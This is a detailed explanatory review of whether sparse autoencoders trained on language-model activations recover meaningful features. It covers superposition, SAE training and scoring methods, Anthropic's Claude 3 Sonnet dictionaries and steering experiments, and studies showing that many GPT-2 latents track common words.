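# Do sparse autoencoders learn semantically meaningful features in language models?

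## How sparse autoencoders extract features from a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. Each part, called a "latent", is a number that is zero on most text and positive on some. The idea predates today's language models. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall that early SAEs trained on images had latents for edges, and that the first ones trained on a small one-layer language model had latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) later described a much larger SAE, with 16 million latents, for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

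Some researchers think the latents capture meanings that the language model has learned, while others think they mostly capture words, punctuation and accidents of training. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "semantically meaningful" should cover, and both parts are hard to follow without knowing how the method works.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer of the model adds something to that vector. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the update in simplified form as

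r′ = r + attention(r) + MLP(r)

where r is the token's vector before the layer and r′ the vector after it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transforms each token's vector by itself. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Because attention has already mixed in the context, the activation for "bank" in a middle layer can carry the information that the passage is about rivers. An SAE that looks at one activation at a time is therefore not blind to context.

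### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

The simplest way to interpret a network would be one neuron at a time, but this works for only some neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Zhao gives the example of a neuron that is active on city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

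The superposition hypothesis is the leading explanation. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". According to the hypothesis, the model stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and it stores more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference is a small problem if features are sparse, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together.

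*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features, each present with probability p. A readout that takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out. When p is 1%, this happens on one token in 10,000, and the readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

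Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

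This evidence comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons will respond to both features without any crowding. Nobody has measured how much crowding and rotation each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained language model. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and used the one in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admit this is slightly circular.

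### Encoder, decoder and loss

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, it should be possible to work backwards from many activations to the stock. This is what an SAE attempts. In the basic form that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, with the symbols slightly simplified, it computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation and z the list of latents. Each row of the matrix E is the encoder vector of one latent, which decides when that latent fires. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂, and the full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary. The vectors b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

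loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Training uses no human labels. The penalty matters for interpretation because the solution is arbitrary without it. As Zhao explains, one can rotate a dense code and reconstruct just as well, so no single coordinate need have a stable meaning. But rotating a sparse code usually makes it no longer sparse.

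*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025), for example, uses Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose activations each have 2,304 numbers. The paper's SAEs have about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 20 are active on each token.

To see what the loss favours, suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has four latents. Each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, and all constants are zero. The activation is x = (1.3, 1.6). A latent's match is the dot product of its encoder vector with x.

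| Latent | Decoder vector | Match with x |
|---|---|---|
| A, French text | (1, 0) | 1.30 |
| B, cooking | (0, 1) | 1.60 |
| C, French recipes | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 |
| D, legal text | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.08 |

One way to describe x is A at 1.3 plus B at 1.6. The reconstruction is perfect, so with λ = 0.4 the loss is 0.4 × 2.9 = 1.16. The other way is C alone at 2.06, which reconstructs x as (1.236, 1.648). The squared error is 0.0064 and the penalty is 0.824, so the loss is lower, at about 0.83. Even if the language model had built this activation from separate features for "French" and "cooking", the SAE would get a lower loss by using a single latent for French recipes, provided that French recipes are common enough in the training text for the dictionary to include one. The loss favours short descriptions, which are not necessarily the ones the model uses.

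### Four ways to keep most latents at zero

The same numbers show a defect of the penalty. If C fires at 1.86 instead of 2.06, the error rises to 0.0464, but the penalty falls to 0.744, so the total drops from 0.83 to 0.79. The basic SAE therefore underestimates how strongly latents fire. ReLU alone also does little to enforce sparsity here. It removes only D, and with A, B and C all active, the reconstruction is about twice as large as it should be. Training with the penalty has to lower the constants in c until most latents stay off.

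TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero. With k = 1, only C stays active, and it keeps its full value of 2.06. This lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly, and Gao and colleagues found that it gave better reconstructions than the ReLU design at the same sparsity.

With a fixed k, every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a full stop or a dense technical term. BatchTopK lets this number vary between tokens. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes the method as keeping the b × k largest values across a batch of b tokens, so the average per token is still k. After training, a single threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

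JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and values above it pass through unchanged while the rest become zero. With a threshold of 1.8 on every latent, C would again stay at 2.06 and the others would go to zero. Training penalises the number of active latents, not the size of their values. That number changes in jumps, so training has no slope to follow and must use an approximate one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that one cannot set the sparsity in advance and has to search for the penalty that produces it.

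### What the standard measurements measure

Researchers usually describe an SAE by its L0, the average number of latents active per token, and its explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Explained variance is calculated by dividing the reconstruction's mean squared error by the mean squared error of always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from one. By these measures, a good SAE explains much of the variance at a low L0.

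Neither number measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". A high-variance direction may also matter little to the model's output. Shi and colleagues report a case from work by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of a single high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction, except on the first token, barely changed the model's output. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's behaviour used two latents for it.

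Researchers can measure the effect on behaviour more directly by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and running the rest of the model. The result depends heavily on the comparison used. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of the performance that the model loses when the activation is set to zero, but zeroing an activation does so much damage that even a crude substitute scores high. In the comparison they prefer, GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so the latents leave out something that the model needs.

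### How a latent gets its label

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered but have no labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to label them. Like many papers, it calls latents "features", but this report keeps the terms separate, as Shi and colleagues do, because whether a latent matches a feature of the model is still to be established. Paulo and colleagues first run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they then give a second language model forty snippets in which it fired, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of the pattern. For example, one latent that fired on "retreat", "circle back" and "regression" got a label about movement or change, often a return or reversal.

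A third step tests the label by measuring how well a language model given only the label can predict where the latent fires. This measure is the latent's auto-interpretability score. In detection scoring, the language model sees whole snippets and predicts which ones the latent fires in. Fuzzing marks particular tokens in each snippet, and the language model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

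The difference between detection and fuzzing scores is relevant to whether latents are local. Paulo and colleagues note that a label that names the right tokens but misses the context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Such a gap may mean that the label describes a word but not the context in which the latent responds to it.

The choice of snippets also biases the labels. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the strongest examples produces specific labels that fail on the latent's weaker firings. Testing those labels only on strong examples hides the failure. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where the explanation "stop" scored highly because the test barely penalized false positives. Because the snippets in this pipeline are 32 tokens long, a latent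 that follows the subject of a whole page is unlikely to be labelled that way. Some of the apparent localness of latents could therefore come from the labelling.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scoring methods with human ratings on 81 latents. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent's score stays the same when the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation or the wording of the explanation changes. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even rewording. Detection was the most stable, but after a fresh draw of examples, its ten best latents overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would produce.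 Averages were much more stable. Across four corpora, the mean detection score for one small model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The scores therefore seem useful when averaged over hundreds of latents, but not very informative about a single latent.

Sparse probing instead starts with a known concept and looks for latents that match it. The researcher collects texts that do and do not have some property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier that may use only one or a few latents to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 properties, trying every latent and keeping the best one for each. If one latent is enough, the dictionary has something close to the concept in that latent. But the method can only find concepts that researchers thought to test, and a latent can do well on a test without representing the tested concept. For example, a latent for the word "referee"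 would separate sports reports from recipes quite well.

### Five claims in "semantically meaningful"

When a paper calls latents meaningful, it may be making any of these claims:

1. The latent is readable. It has a consistent trigger that a person can put into words.
2. It is abstract. It follows a meaning across different wordings and does not fire on the surface cue alone. The opposite is a local pattern, which one can read off the current token or its nearest neighbours.
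3. It reflects something that the language model learned, and not just a regularity of the text that would show up in any network.
4. It is reproducible. A second training run of the SAE, from different random starting weights, would find it again.
5. It is causally relevant. Changing the latent changes what the model writes, in the way the label would lead one to expect.

A latent can be easy to label without being abstract, learned by the model, reproducible or necessary for the model's predictions. Suppose a latent fires on the word "fever" and on nothing else. The explaining model, given forty snippets, labels it "the word 'fever', mostly in talk of illness". This label predicts the firings almost without error, so every auto-interpretability score would rate the latent highly. But the latent is not abstract, because it also fires on "gold fever" and stays at zero on "her temperature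 reached 40 degrees". A text search for "fever" would predict its firings just as well. An SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights (one of several random controls that researchers use) has the same latent, because every token enters the network as its own fixed vector. The latent is therefore not evidence of anything the model learned. A second run of the SAE has no such latent and spreads the word over several broader ones. Setting the latent to zero while the model processes "the child had a fever" does not change the predicted next words, because later layers get the word from other directions.

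A latent can have a clear effect on the model's output even when it is hard to interpret from its inputs, so the claims also can't be ranked with readable latents at the bottom and causal ones at the top. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple trigger in the input. Its detection score is 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. Across the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores were on average slightly easier to explain by their effect on the output. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on their own six-level scale, similarly note that one can read a property's value from the activations without having found the direction in which the model stores it, and that finding the direction does not show how the model uses it.

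A language model has to keep track of words and punctuation to predict the next token, so a local latent, such as one for full stops, may be a correct finding about the model. But it is not evidence that the SAE has found a concept.

In November 2025, Bhalla and colleagues criticized SAEs mainly for missing abstract concepts, writing that they often recover only "token-specific, noisy, or highly local" ones. Their examples are a latent for "The" at the start of sentences and one for sentence endings or full stops. Such latents could arise because language models encode little deep meaning or because the SAE method is flawed in treating each token separately. Bhalla and colleagues think the second explanation is more plausible, and their Temporal SAEs push some latents to stay steady from one token to the next.

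## Evidence for meaning: the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet

The best evidence that SAEs learn meaningful features comes from three that Anthropic trained in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. Some of their latents fire on the same subject in several languages and in photographs. The method had already worked on much smaller models in 2023, but those results were more about whether latents are readable than whether they are abstract.

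### Small models in 2023

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 neurons. The main SAE split the activity of those neurons into 4,096 latents. A member of the team scored latents and neurons blind, giving higher scores when a confident explanation fitted both the text on which a unit fired and the words it made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed "quite interpretable" to the team. The sample had only 162 latents and neurons in total, but it covered the whole range of firing strengths, which matters because many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest examples.

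The latents the paper examines most closely respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Bricken and colleagues call these latents cherry-picked, because they needed contexts that a simple program could recognise in order to check each latent against the program. But a trigger that a simple program can recognise from the characters is close to a local pattern, so although these latents are good evidence that features can be readable, they are poor evidence that features can be abstract.

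Many other latents in the same model combine a word with a context. A larger dictionary had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. One latent for "the" in mathematical text makes words like "denominator" more likely to come next. It is hard to say whether this latent represents the word "the" or the subject of mathematics.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers. They compared the auto-interpretability scores of 150 latents with those of single activation coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. In early layers the latents scored far higher than all of these. By layer 4 they were about level with independent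 component analysis, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. One possible reason for the decline is that latents in late layers are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the scoring method ignores.

The paper also lists the first five latents of one early-layer dictionary. Their order is arbitrary, so nobody selected these five. The label about the number 5 scored 0.57, the one about words with "W" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The labels for surface patterns scored highest, but five latents are too few to generalize from.

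A latent that tracks a surface pattern can still be readable and affect the model's output. One latent fires on apostrophes, and when Cunningham and colleagues removed it from the activation, the main effect was that the model became less likely to predict "s" as the next token.

### Up to 34 million latents for one layer

Before *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), nobody knew whether the method would work on a large production model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all three used the basic ReLU design with a sparsity penalty. Fewer than 300 latents fired on the average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The training data was plain text, with no images and no conversations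 in the format people use with Claude.

To check their labels, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to grade how well each label fitted the text on which the latent fired, using about 1,000 examples for each of four latents. A grade of 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the text, 2 that it was loosely related, 1 that it was only vaguely related or matched text further away, and 0 that it was irrelevant. The grades were consistently high where the latents fired strongly and dropped as the firing weakened.

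These grades measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent fires) but not sensitivity (whether the latent fires when the concept is present). Like the imaginary "fever" latent, a latent that fired only on the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" would get perfect grades without being abstract. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept. Their evidence for abstraction comes from tests they built by hand for individual latents.

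### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The most famous of these latents is in the 34-million dictionary. The examples that activate it most strongly are almost all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. As a basic check of sensitivity, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example they show, this latent fired more strongly on average than any other in the dictionary. Sonnet can also process images, and the latent fires on pictures of the bridge.

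A word detector could not respond to both the Korean and English names, because they have no letters in common. The latent has only one encoder vector, so Sonnet's activations for all these inputs must point partly in the same direction. The SAE might have assembled this direction from a separate part for each language, if its training text contained them all. But it saw no images in training, so it cannot have learned to connect pictures of the bridge with its name. That connection must already have been in Sonnet's activations, which makes the latent good evidence both of abstraction and of something the model had learned.

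One weakness of the image evidence is that the researchers chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Some latents also fire on many kinds of pictures, so to find those specific to a picture of the bridge, the researchers first excluded any that fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate latent then ranked first.

Other latents fire on the bridge's name too. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest are:

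1. the Golden Gate Bridge latent
2. a latent for the word "bridge" in several languages
3. a latent for words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
4. a latent for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again in several languages
5. a latent for the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

At least for this token, the dictionary describes the wording and the thing it refers to, with separate latents for each.

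The researchers then used steering to test whether the latent affects what Sonnet writes. They fixed the latent at a chosen value in the SAE's reconstruction at every token, added back what the reconstruction had missed, and ran the later layers as usual. When they set the latent to ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The direction clearly influences the output in the way the label suggests. But the latent never reaches such a value on ordinary text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the latent does at normal strength. Templeton and colleagues found that steering typically required values outside the normal range to produce interesting results. They suspect this is because several related latents usually fire together, whereas steering changes only one.

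Templeton and colleagues also made a rough comparison with a simpler method, which subtracts the activations for an example without the concept from those for an example with it and steers the model with the difference. With only one or two examples of each concept, this method worked about as well as the latent in two of seven cases and failed in the other five. They write that it might do as well or better with more examples, a possibility that later benchmarks tested.

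### A latent for errors in code

A latent from the 1-million dictionary fires on mistakes in computer code, which are much harder to define than the bridge, a single named object. Templeton and colleagues narrowed down the latent's meaning by changing one thing at a time.

| Input | Does it fire? | What this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Python code with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" | Yes | |
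| The same mistake in C and in Scheme | Yes | A latent for Python errors |
| "Turn rihgt" in English directions | No | A latent for this string, or for typos in general |
| Division by zero | Yes | A latent for typos in code |
| A request to repeat a message −1 times | Yes | A latent for typos in code |

The comparison between code and English prose is especially useful because the misspelled word is the same in both, so a latent that responded only to the string would fire in both. In ordinary text data, the researchers also found the latent firing on array overflows, on false assertions such as 1 == 2, and on attempts to add a string to a number. They do not claim that it covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other latents represent errors too. These tests establish roughly what the latent responds to, but there are too few of them to establish how often it fails.

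Steering worked in both directions. Setting the latent to three times its maximum made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code. When the code contained the misspelled variable, setting the latent to −5 times its maximum made Sonnet give the answer that the code would have produced without the mistake. After a small change to the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the function correctly, though this result depended on the exact wording.

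Another latent in the same dictionary fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on `bar` when the code defines `bar` as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. It even fires when `bar` only calls another function that adds. With this latent set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns the sum.

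### Latents at their normal strength

A different experiment avoids extreme values by setting latents to zero, one at a time, to measure how the next-word prediction changes. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents that contributed most to its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were labeled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles Lakers. The prompt does not mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so the latents for those three match steps a person would take to reach the answer. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

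These latents would have been easy to miss in a ranking by strength, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th strongest on the prompt and the California latent the 97th. Only three of the ten strongest latents were also among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. Templeton and colleagues also note that the strongest latents on a prompt are often about syntax, punctuation or specific words. So the impression that a dictionary consists mostly of local patterns may depend partly on whether one ranks its latents by strength or by effect.

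*Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". For some other prompts, the same method mainly found latents for the input words or the coming output, with no interesting intermediate steps. The paper suggests that the relevant computation in those cases may happen in earlier or later layers.

### How typical are these latents?

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers chose which latents to show. They write that they picked the four in their specificity test because they had straightforward interpretations, and that these four do not represent the dictionaries as a whole. They usually found latents by writing prompts about a concept and seeing which ones fired, and they often kept only those that fired on every relevant prompt and no irrelevant ones. This is a sensible way to search millions of latents, but it is bound to favour those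 that match concepts.

Impressive examples prove that abstract latents exist, but they provide little evidence of how common such latents are, especially in dictionaries this large. If only one in a thousand of the largest dictionary's roughly 12 million working latents were abstract, there would still be about 12,000 of them, far more than any paper could show.

Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to get auto-interpretability scores for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. On average, the latents were significantly more interpretable. They were also more specific on the 0-to-3 scale, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they inspected 50 of each by hand. In a random sample from the 1-million-latent dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, which suggests they were not just copies of neurons.

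These comparisons support the claim that latents are usually more readable than neurons, but that is a fairly low bar, since the median neuron in the 2023 study scored zero. The comparisons also don't measure abstraction, so the 1-million dictionary's latent for "be" in phrases like "want to be" could score very well on both tests. To find out how many latents follow a meaning, one would have to test a random sample of them on different wordings.

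### Dead latents and missing concepts

Many latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and Templeton and colleagues counted these as dead. They made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving only about 12 million of its 34 million latents in use. Some of the dead latents may just fire very rarely, since a latent that fires once in 20 million tokens would more often than not count as dead.

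The dictionaries also lacked latents for many things that Sonnet could recall. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To search for each concept, they ran a short prompt about it, took the five strongest latents on the final token, and had a person judge whether any of the labels specifically named the concept. The reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. The researchers point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York state would together identify New York City.

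A concept was much more likely to have its own latent if it came up often in text. The researchers tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 examples of each. In every dictionary, a concept's chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents.

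This pattern leaves it unclear whether the dictionary reflects the model's concepts or the text used to train the SAE. If Sonnet represents common concepts more clearly, the SAE would find those first. But an SAE would also favour common concepts because its training text contains more examples of them. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because the SAE's training text closely resembled Sonnet's.

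The latents also change with the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary has a single latent for San Francisco, which corresponds to two in the middle dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Anthropic's researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had already seen it in their one-layer model, where one base64 latent became three in a larger dictionary. If all eleven San Francisco latents are meaningful, the broad one may be too, as a summary of them. But then the number of concepts in the dictionary depends on its size, which the researcher chooses, and it is hard to argue that any one size gives the list of concepts the model actually uses.

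Templeton and colleagues think they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. With their methods, a complete search would take far more computing power than training Sonnet did. They also had no independent standard for judging whether a dictionary was right.

### GPT-4 and later Claude models

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, which followed in June 2024, showed that dead latents resulted largely from how dictionaries were trained. Gao and colleagues started each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and also trained dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents had missed. Only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead at the end of training.

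Making the latents readable proved harder. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of random firings, as opposed to the strongest ones, did not yet fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, which covers the same work for a wider audience, says that many latents are hard to interpret, with "many activating with no clear pattern". These findings do not directly contradict the results on Sonnet, because the OpenAI team used a later layer, about five-sixths of the way through the model, and used passages of only 64 tokens, which they think may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

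Gao and colleagues also tried to describe latents by short sequences of tokens, with wildcards for positions where any token would do. For one latent, 97% of the predicted firings occurred, but the pattern predicted only 56% of the actual firings. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. The first latent responds at least partly to a local pattern. This test does not show whether the second responds to something that a short sequence cannot express or has no clear meaning.

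Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) extends the work on Sonnet to newer models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers drew simple faces as text, using both arrangements of keyboard characters and SVG, a format that describes pictures by their shapes and coordinates. They removed every comment that might reveal what the drawings showed. In Haiku 3.5, a latent that fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages also fired on the characters and circles that represented eyes in the drawings.

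Whether the latent fired depended on context. An "@" by itself did not activate it, but an "@" after a few characters that outlined the top of a head did. When the researchers put the eyes before the rest of the face in the text, the latent stopped firing. A language model processes text in order, so nothing it had processed by then identified a small circle as an eye. Latents also sometimes fired on the wrong part of a drawing. In a drawing of a dog, a latent for mouths in Sonnet 4.5 fired on the red collar after the researchers had moved the lines of the real mouth away from the eyes. Such errors suggest that the latent follows the model's best guess about the drawing, which can be wrong.

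Steering also worked on drawings. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a smiling face and turned down a latent associated with the word "smile", it drew a frown. When they turned the latent down about half as much, it drew a straight mouth. The researchers ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The examples are again hand-picked and the models are again proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments or draw their own random samples from these models. However, Gao and colleagues released a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019.

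## Latents that stand for common words: a study of GPT-2

Anyone can examine the public SAEs for GPT-2 small, including latents that nobody selected as interesting examples. Joseph Bloom released one set of these SAEs, with 24,576 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined the first 21 latents of Bloom's SAE for layer 8. Nine fire on a single token, such as "told", "example" or "With". Four fire on a set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and three fire on particular pairs, such as a number followed by "s", as in "20s". Four others seemed to depend at least partly on earlier text, and the researchers could not explain the remaining one.

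Dooms and Wilhelm think that many latents reflect how often words occur in the training text more than anything interesting about the model. They say this happens because activations depend heavily on the last few tokens, and SAEs train on the same few words over and over.

### Why common words get latents

An activation in a deep layer still resembles the one its token would produce without any context. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on about 38,000 prompts. They compared the activation of each prompt's final token with the activations the model produces for single tokens preceded only by the marker that begins a text. The similarity between the final token's activations with and without the rest of the prompt was high in every layer and model they tested.

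High similarity is weak evidence by itself, because activations for unrelated texts can also point in similar directions. But in more than 20% of prompts, the closest match in the vocabulary was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one, such as its capitalized form. This held even for Gemma 2B, a Google model with about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full activation.

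Text is also very repetitive. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, some short sequences occur over a million times as often as an arbitrary one. The SAE's loss is an average over tokens, so the value of a latent depends on how often it fires and how much squared error it saves each time. The following numbers are invented:

| Latent | Firings per million tokens | Squared error saved per firing | Total saved |
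|---|---|---|---|
| The word "said" | 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 |
| Beekeeping | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Sport | 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |

The latent for "said" removes 200 times as much error as the one for beekeeping, so an SAE with a limited dictionary would cover many words before it covered beekeeping. The latent for sport removes even more, because a broad topic can cover every token in a passage, so frequency does not always favour words over topics. But an SAE limits how many latents can fire on each token. On the word "said" in a match report, the "said" latent removes four times as much error as the sport latent, and if enough other latents also remove more error than the sport latent, the sport latent will not fire.

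Two of Dooms and Wilhelm's measurements on Bloom's SAEs fit this account. When they fed in single tokens, the SAEs reconstructed common ones more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer latents. The relation between frequency and accuracy was weaker for pairs of tokens.

Less common words tend to share a latent with words of similar meaning. For example, one of the 21 latents fires on "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". This latent is semantic in a limited sense, because it responds to a meaning shared by different words. It is also local, because a list of synonyms would predict its firings about as well as the shared meaning would.

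### How many latents are word latents?

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They do not explain how they arrived at either number. The two groups presumably overlap, since a latent for "the" would also fire on "of the".

Their figures for layer 8 are easier to interpret. When they fed GPT-2 each token on its own, 76% of the latents fired on at least one. This test is lenient because each latent has about 50,000 chances to fire, so they also checked whether these tokens predict where the latent fires in longer text. Among the latents that had fired, the token that activated the latent most strongly was a correct prediction for 39%, and at least one token was correct for 66%. These are about 30% and 50% of all the latents in the layer.

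That range is probably the most useful estimate, because it concerns what latents do in ordinary text. The hand count of nine in 21, or 43%, falls within it. But the range applies to one layer of a small model from 2019. Dooms and Wilhelm first presented the work at a workshop in 2024, and their evidence from larger models covers activations and reconstruction quality, not the share of latents that stand for words. That share also depends on dictionary size. They found that latents in small dictionaries rarely stand for individual tokens, while those in large ones respond to fewer and more specific tokens.

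The other 24% of latents at layer 8 did not fire on any single token. Some of them also did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that these latents behaved in more interesting, semantic ways. The size of this last group is unclear. A longer online account of the work, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, gives 24% as the share of latents that respond to no short sequence.

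A much stricter definition leaves almost no word latents at layer 8. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied three conditions to Bloom's SAEs. The latent's second-highest activation had to be at most 70% of its highest, variants of one word had to fill at least 60% of its top 20 places, and the token had to be a whole word. Only 364 of the 294,912 latents in the 12 layers passed, or 0.12%. (The paper gives 1.48% because it divides by the number of latents in a single layer.) Of these, 331 were in layer 0, before the model has mixed in any context, and one was in layer 8.

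These conditions exclude many latents that people would normally call word latents. For example, a latent that fired equally strongly on "keep" and "Keep" would fail the first condition. Without the whole-word condition, the count rises from 364 to 4,227. The strict count mainly shows that few latents beyond layer 0 respond to one word far more strongly than to everything else, so it does not refute the estimate of 30% to 50%.

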